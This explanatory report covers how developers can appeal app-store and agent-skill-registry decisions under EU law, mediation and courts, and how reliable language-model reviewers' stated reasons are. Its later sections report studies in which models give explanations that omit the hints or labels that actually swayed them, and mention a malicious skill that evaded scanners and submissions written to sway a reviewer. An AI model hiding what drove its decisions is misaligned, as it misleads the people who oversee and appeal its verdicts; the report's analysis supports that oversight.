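A developer whose appeal to the platform fails can go to a dispute settlement body certified under the Digital Services Act, to a mediator or to court. The first two are usually free, but neither can order the platform to restore an app. A court can, but only if the platform has broken a law or a contract term.

| Route | Who may use it | Cost to the developer | Usual time | Does the result bind the platform? |
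|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21 settlement body | Developers protected by the Digital Services Act, against all but small platforms | Free or a nominal fee | Up to 90 days, or 180 for complex disputes | No |
| Google Play mediation | Developers offering apps to users in the European Economic Area (EEA); the UK has a similar scheme | Free, apart from the developer's own lawyers | 30 to 45 business days to the session | Only if both sides sign a settlement |
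| Apple mediation | Developers established in the EU | Free, apart from the developer's own lawyers | 30 to 45 business days to the session | Only if both sides sign a settlement |
| Court | Anyone with a legal claim that the court can hear | Court and lawyers' fees | Days for an emergency order, sometimes years for a final result | Yes |

### Settlement bodies that accept app store disputes

National regulators certify the Article 21 bodies, and a developer can choose any body that covers the dispute and works in a suitable language. As of April 2026, the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed nine, two of which, User Rights and Appeals Centre Europe, handled only social media.

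The clearest choice for developers is ADR Center in Italy. It accepts disputes over app removals and closed developer accounts on Google Play and, according to its *ODS Service* page for Apple, on the App Store. Platform Control, in Germany, was due to cover all very large platforms from May 2026, which would include both stores. A Hungarian body takes "all types of disputes", but only in Hungarian. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia covers breaches of online platforms' terms. Their entries don't mention app stores, so developers may want to ask whether they accept such disputes before preparing a case.

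ADR Center's rules apply to online platforms in general, so the maker of a browser extension could try bringing a dispute there too. But small platforms don't have to cooperate, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. A skill registry with 20 employees could therefore ignore the proceedings.

Article 21 covers the same decisions as the Act's internal complaint system, so it is equally unclear whether a developer can use it when a store refuses an app before publication. However, Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* lists traders it rejected or suspended for failing identity verification among those who can use a settlement body. A developer who can't open an account may therefore have a clearer right to outside review than one whose first app is refused.

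### What a settlement body can examine

Under ADR Center's *ODS Regulation* (2025), a developer must complain to the platform before filing and must file within 12 months of the decision. The Czech regulator says Article 21 doesn't require a prior complaint, but ADR Center won't take a case without one. The developer should also attach all the evidence at the start, because the evaluator, an outside expert, normally ignores documents that arrive later.

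The platform then has 20 days to answer. If it doesn't, the evaluator can decide from the developer's documents alone. The evaluator must disclose any conflict of interest and give reasons for the decision. An outside evaluator can also offer more languages than the platform. According to ADR Center's *App removed from Google Play or developer account terminated*, Google answers appeals only in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, whereas ADR Center works in 16.

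An evaluator still depends on the platform for some of the evidence. A developer can supply the app if the dispute is about what it does, but if Google closed an account because of a link to a banned developer, only Google can show what the link was.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions on social media disputes in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform didn't provide the disputed content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150. A default decision doesn't establish that the suspension was wrong, and the platform can disregard it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also identifies platform participation and information-sharing as limits on the system. Eder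 and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in stronger settlement bodies, but the Centre's figures support their finding.

### Why so few disputes reach these bodies

Apple recorded one Article 21 dispute over the App Store in the first half of 2025, and it was still pending at the end of June. According to PPC Land, Apple recorded none in the first half of 2026. Google's *EU DSA Report* (2025) lists 33 disputes for Google Play in the first half of 2025, including any brought by ordinary users.

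Google Play also received far more internal complaints than the App Store. The share that went on to a settlement body was roughly

*33 ÷ 32,750 ≈ 0.10%* for Google Play

*1 ÷ 1,337 ≈ 0.07%* for the App Store

These comparisons are rough, since some disputes will have begun with complaints from an earlier period, but they give little reason to look for an obstacle specific to Apple. At Google Play's rate, the 1,652 complaints Apple received in the first half of 2026 would have led to one or two disputes, so the fact that Apple had none could be due to chance.

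The low share at both stores can't be explained only by the fact that decisions don't bind the platform, though that may put developers off. Appeals Centre Europe has no binding powers either, and it received over 24,000 disputes in a year. Developers may also not know which body to use. Apple tells them about the right but warns that some bodies cover only certain social networks, and leaves them to check which ones can take their case. Many of those who lose accounts for fraud would also gain little from an independent review.

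Time may matter most for developers who could win. A corrected app can be back in the store within days, while a settlement body may take three months. No survey of developers has tested these explanations against each other.

Google reports implementing none of the decisions that settlement bodies made against it in the first half of 2025. The bodies decided 11 Google Play disputes on the merits, six against Google and five for it, with a median time of 86 days. They also fully or partially reversed 60 decisions about Google's other services.

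Some developers or users may still have benefited, because Google reviews each eligible case before the settlement body issues a verdict. If Google reverses its decision then, the case may close without a verdict and never count as an implemented decision. Another ten Google Play disputes ended without a decision, and some of those developers or users may have got what they wanted.

### The developer who reported a €250 payment

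In *How to Beat Google Play's Developer Account Rejection Using ADR*, the developer SoftwareDevs mvpfactory.io recounts applying for a Google Play account with passport photos and a business identification number. Google rejected the identity verification without explanation. Support sent template replies to two of the developer's five requests and closed the other three without answering.

The developer then filed a case with ADR Center under Article 21. Google reversed its decision after receiving the complaint, approved the account and paid €250 in costs. The developer says the whole process took about a month.

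This is a single first-person account from a company blog, without independent corroboration. It fits the published rules, since Google accepts that failed identity checks are eligible for outside review. The €250 was a fee for the proceedings, not compensation, and ADR Center charges the platform its fees whatever the outcome. ADR Center reportedly called the complaint "fully justified" because Google had reversed its decision, so the phrase doesn't show that an evaluator had examined the passport photos.

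The developer also blames Google's automated systems, though the account doesn't establish that software made the decision. The procedure apparently corrected the result, but the developer doesn't report ever learning what was wrong with the application.

### A Google Play case in mediation

A mediator helps the two sides reach an agreement but doesn't decide who is right. Apple and Google both use the Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution (CEDR), an independent mediation organisation, and pay for the mediation.

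Suppose Google suspends an app for secretly uploading users' contacts. The developer appeals, saying it removed the responsible library two versions ago, but Google rejects the appeal. The developer can then apply online for mediation under CEDR's *The Google Play Mediation Scheme*, with a summary of up to 500 words. CEDR passes the request to Google, which has 10 business days to respond.

Under its commitments to the UK regulator, Google can respond to a mediation request by reversing the decision, which makes mediation unnecessary, or by agreeing to mediate. It can also refuse if the request is outside the scheme, or if the evidence it holds shows that the developer is "clearly not in compliance". This last ground is a serious weakness because, if Google's file wrongly shows the old library in the current version, Google could rely on the same mistake to refuse mediation.

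If Google agrees, the mediator contacts both sides within five business days of being appointed and speaks to each privately. The two sides exchange written summaries, ideally at least 10 business days before a joint online session. The scheme allows up to seven hours of work on each case, typically three for preparation and four for the session. CEDR tells both sides to bring someone with authority to settle, so our developer could show the code to a person able to restore the app. If the two sides agree on terms, the signed settlement binds them.

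CEDR says that 85% of mediations end in settlement, but it gives this figure in a general explanation of mediation, not as a result for Google Play. A settlement rate among completed mediations would also leave out refused requests. If Google refused 80 of 100 requests and 85% of the other 20 settled, 17 developers would get an agreement. CEDR's descriptions of the Apple and Google schemes don't give the number of requests, refusals or settlements. The report that Google promised the UK regulator will cover internal appeals, but its listed contents don't include mediation.

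According to CEDR's *Apple EU Mediation*, Apple's scheme is open only to developers established in the EU. Eligibility for Google's scheme depends instead on where the app's users are. But Apple's is broader in that it covers developers who "intend to offer" an app in the EU, so it can apply to an app that Apple has never published. It also covers Apple's checks on apps distributed outside its store.

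The developer must apply within four weeks of the App Review Board's decision, and Apple then has 15 working days to respond. The Board's decision stands unless the parties settle.

Apple can also withdraw if the developer submits the same app or update for review during the mediation. If a lightly corrected version counts as the same app, the developer has to choose between disputing the decision and trying to get back into the store sooner.

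### What courts have required

Courts usually consider whether the platform broke a law or its contract, not whether a reviewer judged an app correctly. American contracts with app stores give the platform a lot of freedom.

*Epic Games v. Apple* shows that an urgent court order can block a platform's action but may leave the developer with little protection afterwards. In August 2020 Epic added its own payment option to the game Fortnite, in breach of Apple's rules. Apple removed the game and threatened to close Epic's other accounts, including the one for Unreal Engine, software that many studios use to build games. Eleven days after the removal, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Apple from acting against the Unreal Engine account, which belonged to a separate Epic company that had not broken its agreement. The judge refused to order Fortnite's return because Epic could fix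 that itself by removing the payment option.

In her final judgment in 2021, the judge ruled that Apple had lawfully ended its agreement with Epic and could, at its "sole discretion", also end its agreements with any company Epic controlled. An appeals court upheld the contract ruling in 2023. The judgment concerned companies under common control, so it doesn't settle whether a store may close a business's account because of a former employee.

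A developer who has broken no rule can also lose in court. *Coronavirus Reporter v. Apple* (2023) began when Apple refused an app that collected people's reports of Covid symptoms, because it accepted Covid apps only from recognised institutions. The same appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the plaintiffs hadn't defined a plausible market for their competition claim or identified a contract term that Apple had broken.

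A false warning may be easier to challenge when it comes from a competitor. The security company Malwarebytes labelled programs from its rival Enigma Software as threats. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), an appeals court held that calling a rival's software "malicious" could be a factual claim that a court can test, rather than just an opinion. Enigma relied on a false advertising law that protects competitors, so most skill publishers couldn't use that law against a registry.

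European courts have ordered platforms to change their practices in two related disputes. In one, Aptoide, a Portuguese company that runs a rival Android store, announced in 2018 that a Lisbon court had ordered Google to stop its malware scanner from removing Aptoide's app from users' phones. This is the closest of these cases to a developer contesting a scanner's verdict, although the public account came mainly from Aptoide, which won.

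In the second dispute, the social network X had made the account of a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, harder to find. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had failed to give him the statement of reasons that Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires. That article protects developers too. But Mekić also won under consumer law, because X's terms gave it too much freedom to restrict a service he had paid for. A company that sells apps couldn't use that argument.

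## Can a language model's stated reasons be relied on in an appeal?

A developer who takes a dispute to a settlement body or a court may have to answer a reason that a language model wrote. The reason will usually be clear and specific, but language models can write just as fluently about problems that don't exist, so how well it reads is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right.

Suppose a registry's model labels a backup skill malicious because line 14 copies the user's log folder to an unknown server. An appeal could test that reason for:

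- accuracy: whether line 14 does what the model described
- faithfulness: whether line 14 is what led the model to its verdict
- repeatability: whether the model would reach the same verdict if it read the same files again

A reason can have one of these properties without the others. For example, line 14 may do exactly what the model described, even though the verdict depended mainly on the publisher's earlier bans.

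### Is the cited fact in the submission?

Accuracy is the easiest property to check, because the developer and the appeal reviewer can both open the file. How often models describe code accurately depends heavily on the model and the task. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) tested a small model trained specifically to find security flaws. On functions known to be vulnerable, the model cited 70 of the 80 lines that a reference analysis had identified, and no others. About 95% of the names it quoted from the code appeared there exactly.

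General-purpose models did worse on open questions about code. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 invented details when answering 58.3% of the questions on average. The model that did this least often still did so on 6 of the 15 questions. The test is small, and the average probably overstates the problem for current reviewers because the models tested are now old.

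A model's stated reason can also be wrong about what is missing. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) gave small open models short profiles of several candidates and asked which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In a pilot with three models, about 32% of the specific complaints named a fact that was in the profile. Mozilla made the same kind of mistake when it said that uBlock Origin Lite had no privacy policy, although a person was probably responsible. A developer can rebut such a claim by showing where the item appears.

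With skills, the cited fact is often correct but doesn't support the conclusion. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* examined 2,790 findings that led several detectors, some of which use language models, to block harmless skills. The largest group (36%) concerned access to passwords, keys or local files. One blocked skill, clawcall, makes phone calls for its user. It had sent its access key to the ClawCall service that issued it, which is how a program normally logs in.

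In the four largest groups of findings, which make up most of the total, roughly 29% misread the text or had too little support. Most of the others described something real but not malicious. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), by the publishers of a library of skills, reports the same pattern as clawcall's and treats it as a systematic false positive. But the publishers also found and fixed a real fault behind one warning about stolen data, so a publisher shouldn't dismiss a whole category of warnings because many of them are wrong.

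A publisher's best response to such a finding may be to accept the fact but dispute the inference drawn from it. Clawcall's publisher could agree that the skill sends a key and show that it sends the key to the service that issued it. An appeal form that only asks whether the finding is "correct" would make this argument harder to present.

A platform could also check its reasons before sending them. *HalluJudge* (2026), a study at the software company Atlassian, tested an automatic check that detects code-review comments the code doesn't support. The check scored 0.85 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and cost an average of $0.009 per assessment. A check like this should catch some invented details, but it might not catch a reason that accurately describes something harmless.

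### What an accurate reason can leave out

An accurate reason may still be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing both because its assets are too high and because it already owns a suitable home. A model gives only the first reason. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused because of the home.

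Arunkumar V tested 20 models' explanations of refusals under seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. Because the rules were exact, a program could calculate whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the refusal. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, no change to the cited facts would have reversed it.

When several reasons applied, the most advanced models cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. With four or more independent reasons, the advanced models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every applicable rule raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve.

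Asking another model whether an explanation is correct doesn't reveal this problem, because the explanation is correct. Three model judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness. When Arunkumar V instead asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

App and skill rules are less exact than these, so the percentages may not carry over, but the problem probably does, because a skill can break several rules at once. If a publisher deletes line 14 and the registry then rejects the skill for something on line 30, the first reason may still have been accurate. Similarly, an appeal that refutes only the stated reason may fail because the skill breaks another rule.

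### Did the stated reason drive the verdict?

Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can directly observe a model's true reason. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes explanations that leave out a factor that influenced the answer from those that cite a factor that didn't. In most experiments, researchers look for omissions by adding a hint to a question, checking whether the model's answer changes, and then checking whether its explanation mentions the hint.

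Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that models' explanations left out hints that had influenced their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The models were given 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer from the user, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

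A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the intermediate reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This matters for appeals because a developer normally receives only the final explanation. The rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Models that judge other people's work can also fail to mention what influenced their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and explain why. They attached invented labels, such as a date of 1950 to one text and 2025 to the other, then swapped the labels. On factual answers, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the text labelled as newer, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Two open models mentioned the dates in 46% and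 57% of their explanations and were still swayed by them.

These judges are several generations old, and each test used only 100 pairs of texts. The labels in those tests should have had no influence, whereas a registry may have good reason to consider who published a skill, as ClawHub's reviewer does when it considers publishers and their moderation history. If those factors decide a case but the explanation quotes only line 14, the publisher could refute the objection to line 14 and still lose the appeal. Submissions may also contain text meant to sway the reviewer.

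To test whether a model's stated reason affected its choice, Rastogi supplied the fact that the model said was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In one run with three small models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The odds ratio was 3.57, with a wide plausible range of 1.54 to 8.26. The result wasn't statistically significant with a different group of models, or when the original models chose from six candidates instead of four.

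In Rastogi's strongest result, with six candidates, adding an irrelevant sentence to the candidate the model had criticised changed its choice more often than adding one to a candidate it hadn't mentioned. So a model may change its decision when somebody edits the thing it criticised, even if the edit doesn't address the criticism. If a registry approves a skill after the publisher deletes line 14, the approval therefore doesn't prove that line 14 caused the rejection.

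An unfaithful reason can still be a good ground for removal. If line 14 sends the user's passwords to a thief, the registry should remove the skill, whatever led the model to flag it. The appeal reviewer can confirm what line 14 does by reading the file, without knowing how the model reached its verdict.

Faithfulness matters more when the developer has disproved the stated reason and the platform won't change its decision, or when the developer suspects an undisclosed criterion. It may also matter under EU law, because the Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons to include the facts the platform relied on. A true fact that the model added after the decision arguably doesn't meet that requirement.

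A model's stated reasons may be more reliable if it has to record its evidence before it reaches a verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) made model judges record evidence with quotations before stating a preference, and didn't let them edit that record afterwards. In tests on 1,000 summaries, this made the verdicts and explanations less sensitive to misleading labels. This method doesn't guarantee that the model chose its evidence impartially.

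### Would the same submission get the same verdict again?

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same model can give different verdicts on identical files. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero should make it choose the most likely word each time, but small numerical differences in how computers process requests can still change the result.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro at this setting. The model judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reported a smaller check, in which two runs of a model called Luna agreed on 71 of 82 judgments. It repeated the test with a specialised decision model that also gives probabilities. That model's verdicts changed only when the average probability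 was within 0.1 of an even split, which suggests that changed verdicts can identify borderline cases.

Tools that vet skills can vary much more. *Demystifying Detectors* ran four of these tools three times each on the same skills, using the open model Qwen3.6. The table shows how often a tool's three verdicts on a skill were not all the same.

| Tool | Most difficult set of skills | Six other sets |
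|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner, from Cisco | 16.3% | 1.2–6.3% |
| skill-vetter, from a community developer | 33.3% | 2.5–11.0% |
| SkillSpector, from Nvidia | 57.4% | 11.7–42.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 64.3% | 11.2–31.9% |

The most difficult set came from real registries, and all 34 of its harmless skills had originally been labelled malicious. Most skills are probably easier to judge, but a disputed skill is more likely than most to be difficult, so the first column may be more relevant to appeals. ClawHub uses SkillSpector and Tencent's scanner, but it may not run them with Qwen3.6, and it makes its own final decision.

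The tools' overall precision and recall hardly changed between runs, because mistakes on some skills replaced mistakes on others. A registry that monitored only those scores would think its reviewer was stable, even though a harmless skill could pass in one run and fail in another.

If a verdict changes when nothing else has, it is weak evidence against the developer. A single rescan isn't much better evidence, whatever the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared repeated verdicts on 29 tasks and found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability. Scanning a skill several times could show whether the original verdict was typical, and a split result would be a good reason for a person to review the skill.

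A consistent verdict can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement between repeated runs on one benchmark. But reversing the order of the two answers it was comparing changed its verdict in 18.9% of cases on that benchmark and 36.7% on another. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts in only 2% to 4% of cases. A registry usually judges one skill at a time, so this problem may not arise, but a model could repeat some other bias just as consistently.

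### When the model or its instructions change

A platform can also change its reviewer. *Demystifying Detectors* ran the same tools with three different models, and the number of harmless skills they blocked, out of 591, sometimes changed dramatically:

| Tool | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | 37 | 42 | 182 |
| SkillSpector | 41 | 61 | 131 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 80 | 43 | 50 |
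| skill-scanner | 105 | 104 | 98 |

With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter blocked nearly five times as many harmless skills as with Qwen3.6, but it caught only slightly more malicious ones (94.6% versus 93.0%). GPT-5.4 wasn't worse with every tool, so a registry can judge a model only by testing it in the system that will use it.

The model's instructions also affect its judgments. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address common mistakes, the average number of harmless skills it blocked with GPT-5.4 on one test fell from 66 to 9 out of 150. It also missed fewer malicious skills. But on a benchmark the researchers hadn't used to develop the changes, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed an average of 114 of 154 malicious skills, up from 109.

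A skill could therefore pass in May and fail in June even though neither its files nor the registry's rules had changed. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that a different model or configuration could move ClawHub's boundary between "clean" and "suspicious". That boundary affects far more publishers than the one for "malicious". The new verdict may be correct, since a better model may detect a fault that the old one missed. But the publisher should be able to ask what the new model found in the unchanged files, and the registry shouldn't treat the changed verdict as evidence that the publisher did something new.

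ClawHub's publishers can investigate this question better than most, because they can run its review software themselves. The first public release of OpenClaw's software could also run the reviewer on standard test sets of skills, so anyone with access to the necessary services could switch models and count how many verdicts changed. A developer rejected by an app store has no comparable way to test the reviewer.

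### How often do tools flag harmless skills?

Published false-positive rates range from zero to more than half. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 60 harmless skills, and the scanner flagged 33. Adding a small language model increased the number to 40. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner flagged only 1.1% of harmless skills, but with the settings used there it also missed nearly all the malicious ones.

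A scanner's measured false-positive rate also depends on which harmless skills it is tested on. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which introduced a scanner called SkillFortify, reports no false positives on 270 harmless skills. SkillFortify's developers generated those skills to contain no malicious behaviour, and they acknowledge that real skills would be a harder test. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, SkillFortify flagged 49.9% of harmless skills.

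| Tool and study | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious skills caught |
|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* | 6.3% | 93.0% |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6, in the same study | 17.8% | 95.1% |
| Cisco's scanner with a small language model, in *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 67% | 85% |
| Cisco's scanner, in *MaliciousSkillBench* | 1.1% | 2.5% |
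| SkillFortify, in *MaliciousSkillBench* | 49.9% | 25.3% |
| SkillFortify, in its developers' own test | 0% | 92.6% |

It matters to a publisher whether a false flag leads to a warning or a block. *SkillGate* (2026) compared its own scanner with others on 1,500 harmless skill files. One scanner that used a language model flagged only 11 files but rated all of them critical, so a registry that blocks critical findings would have blocked them all. SkillGate's scanner flagged 17 but rated only three severely enough to block.

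In the study closest to ClawHub's actual practice, Xiong and Zhang compared the registry's scanners with human judgments. Two annotators decided whether each skill raised a concern that a person should review, a broader test than whether it was malicious, and settled their disagreements by discussion. ClawHub's language-model scanner flagged about 19% of the skills they thought needed no flag and missed about 39% of those they would have flagged. An estimated 67% of the skills it flagged deserved it, with a plausible range of 56% to 78%.

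These estimates cover only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could still obtain, so they may not hold for the whole registry. They suggest that ClawHub's language model was accurate enough that users should not ignore its warnings, but wrong often enough that publishers should not simply accept them.

### Why most flagged skills may be harmless

Even an accurate reviewer can flag more harmless skills than malicious ones if malicious skills are rare. For example, suppose that 1% of the 67,453 skills in OpenClaw's dataset are malicious, and that the reviewer catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, and the false-positive rate is lower than most of those in the table.

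| | Skills | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 675 | 641 |
| Harmless | 66,778 | 1,336 |
| Total | 67,453 | 1,977 |

About 68% of the flagged skills are harmless:

*1,336 ÷ 1,977 ≈ 68%*

In this example, only 32% of the reviewer's flags are right, even though it clears 98% of harmless skills. A registry could truthfully advertise the 98% figure, and many people would misread it as the share of flags that are right.

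In general, let *m* be the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious skills that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags. The share of flagged skills that are harmless is

*(1 − m)f ÷ ((1 − m)f + mr)*

The result depends heavily on *m*, which nobody knows for ClawHub. *Demystifying Detectors* cites Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%. If that were the true rate and the reviewer performed as before, 93% of flagged skills would be harmless. If *m* were 1% but the reviewer had the rates measured for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, 87% of flagged skills would be harmless.

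These percentages describe flagged skills before anyone has checked the reasons. If the appeal reviewer finds that line 14 of the backup skill sends the logs to an undisclosed server that the publisher controls, that is strong evidence against the skill, however many other flags were wrong. But if an earlier line lets the user choose the server, as in the Portuguese example, the stated reason fails, and the flag alone is not enough to call the skill malicious.

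## What explanation and appeal rights should language-model reviewers carry?

A language model's flag is often a good reason to inspect a skill, but a poor reason to close an account without further checks. Publishers need to know exactly what the model flagged and to be able to reach a person who can overrule it. EU law already gives many developers some of these rights after a removal, but it is less clear whether they apply after a refusal or a warning label.

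### What a notice should contain

The Santa Clara Principles, content-moderation standards that digital-rights groups launched in 2018 and later expanded, already cover much of what a good notice should contain. Under them, a company should identify the content at fault, for example with an excerpt, name the specific clause it broke, and disclose whether automated detection found it. Apple and Google are among the companies that endorsed the principles, but very few platforms kept their commitments, according to the principles' own website.

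The experiments on language models suggest telling a publisher that such a model made the judgment, and not just that "automated means" did. A publisher who knows that a model read the skill can look for a sentence it may have misread, whereas a match with known malware calls for a different response. Some developers will blame the model for correct verdicts, which is the main objection to this disclosure, but an appeal form can include a field for the fact they think is wrong.

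A notice should also explain how to fix the fault. The UK government's voluntary *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023) asks stores to make clear what would have to change for a rejected app to be accepted. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar idea from computer science, the "flipset", a list of changes a person could make to reverse a model's decision. A flipset offers recourse but not a way to contest the decision, so a notice should also invite the developer to dispute the finding.

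In March 2026 ClawHub's model labeled a security-audit skill suspicious because it referred to an outside threat database without declaring how it would connect. The publisher could fix that by declaring the connection or deleting the reference, but ClawHub addressed its guidance to users, advising them to ask the publisher about the gap before installing the skill.

The strongest objection to giving publishers detailed reasons is that attackers read them too. Unit 42 found a malicious skill on ClawHub that evaded ClawScan and VirusTotal because one of its files was too big for the scanners. A registry that told publishers about such a size limit would also be telling attackers how to evade its scanners.

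A registry can usually explain a rejection without helping attackers if it describes the fault in the submission but not how it detects such faults. Someone who planted a harmful instruction on line 31 learns little from a notice that quotes the line, except that the registry found it. Advice on fixing the fault is more useful to an attacker because it describes how to pass review, so a registry could omit it when a skill has no legitimate purpose.

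The Santa Clara Principles let companies exempt malware from the requirement to give notice, provided they publish the exemption. That is too broad for a reviewer that sometimes mistakes harmless skills for malware, because a developer wrongly accused of malware especially needs to know the reasons. It would be better to withhold from the developer only the details that reveal a detection method, and to show those details to whoever hears the appeal.

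### A record of the review

A verdict can change because the skill changed, or because the registry changed its model, instructions or scanners. To tell which, a registry has to record all four. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends decision logs and audit trails in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist doesn't specify model versions or prompts, so the need to record them is an inference from the evidence that they affect verdicts.

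One objection is that a complete record would expose the model's instructions to attackers. If the instructions are secret, the publisher could receive the model's version number and the scanners' findings, while the appeal reviewer sees the complete record. ClawHub has less reason for secrecy because it already publishes its review software. According to OpenClaw, other registries can use the software for free, so a small registry wouldn't have to build its own.

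A longer record doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested language models that reviewed another model's proposals, and required them to copy one more figure into their written review. Across 288 cases, one model's exactly correct answers fell from 23 to 17, while another's rose from 24 to 34. The record is more useful for comparing two verdicts, or for an outside audit, than for helping the reviewer judge.

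### Answering before the sanction

Lyons and colleagues explain that best practice under Australian administrative law is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let them respond. Material Theme's developer says Microsoft gave him no such chance.

Publishers could also answer some objections in advance. In May 2026 OpenClaw advised them to explain "unusual but intentional behavior" in a note to ClawScan. Its current moderation guidance omits that advice, although OpenClaw still lists "publisher-provided context" as something ClawScan considers. A note wouldn't delay anything and could prevent many mistakes about skills that need passwords or run commands. But a malicious publisher can also write a convincing note, so the model should check its claims against the files.

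Waiting for an answer can be dangerous when the software is malicious. Two of the five skills that Unit 42 found unblocked on ClawHub installed programs that steal data from Macs, and they put more users at risk the longer they stayed online. Under the UK code, stores should take down an app within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious, and the developer then has seven days to appeal.

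This is a good argument for hiding a suspicious skill immediately, but a weaker one for closing the publisher's account on the same day. Once a registry has hidden the skill and frozen new uploads, the publisher can do little further harm through the registry while preparing an answer. The UK code also treats removing an app and notifying its users as separate steps. If a developer appeals the removal of an app that the store hasn't judged malicious, the store doesn't notify the app's users until the appeal is over.

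### A person who can reverse the verdict

The Santa Clara Principles call for human review by someone who took no part in the original decision and will consider new information. The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions about consumers define the reviewer's role in more detail. They let a business avoid some duties if it offers an appeal to a person who knows how to interpret the system's output and has the authority to change the decision, according to the law firm Lowenstein (2025).

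The EU has gone furthest for people who find work through platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Under the Platform Work Directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. A platform that has infringed the worker's rights must correct the decision or, if it can't, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

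Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) into national law. It covers work organised through platforms, so it wouldn't normally help a developer who sells an app through a store. Its article on reasons and review also excludes business users, as defined in the P2B Regulation. That exclusion is harder to justify now that business users may lose their own complaint procedure.

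The Directive is a good model for account terminations, because losing an account can end a developer's income just as it can end a driver's. It is a worse model for blocking malware, because a harmful skill uploaded on a Friday night might stay online until Monday if a person had to approve every temporary block.

### Will the person simply agree with the model?

People who can overrule software often do so badly. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. They followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether the system was fair or biased. The European Commission (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

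Wrong automated suggestions can mislead experts too. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience.

A reviewer may also be afraid to overrule the model. Reviewers could lose their jobs for releasing a skill that turns out to steal passwords, while upholding a mistaken removal will probably go unnoticed. The Platform Work Directive addresses this by protecting people who oversee automated decisions from dismissal and other adverse treatment for doing that work.

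In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* makes a more basic objection, that people can introduce errors into correct output and that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. That is a good reason not to have a person re-decide every verdict. It is a less persuasive argument against human review of appeals, because the developer may supply a fact the model never had, and disputed verdicts are more likely to be wrong than undisputed ones.

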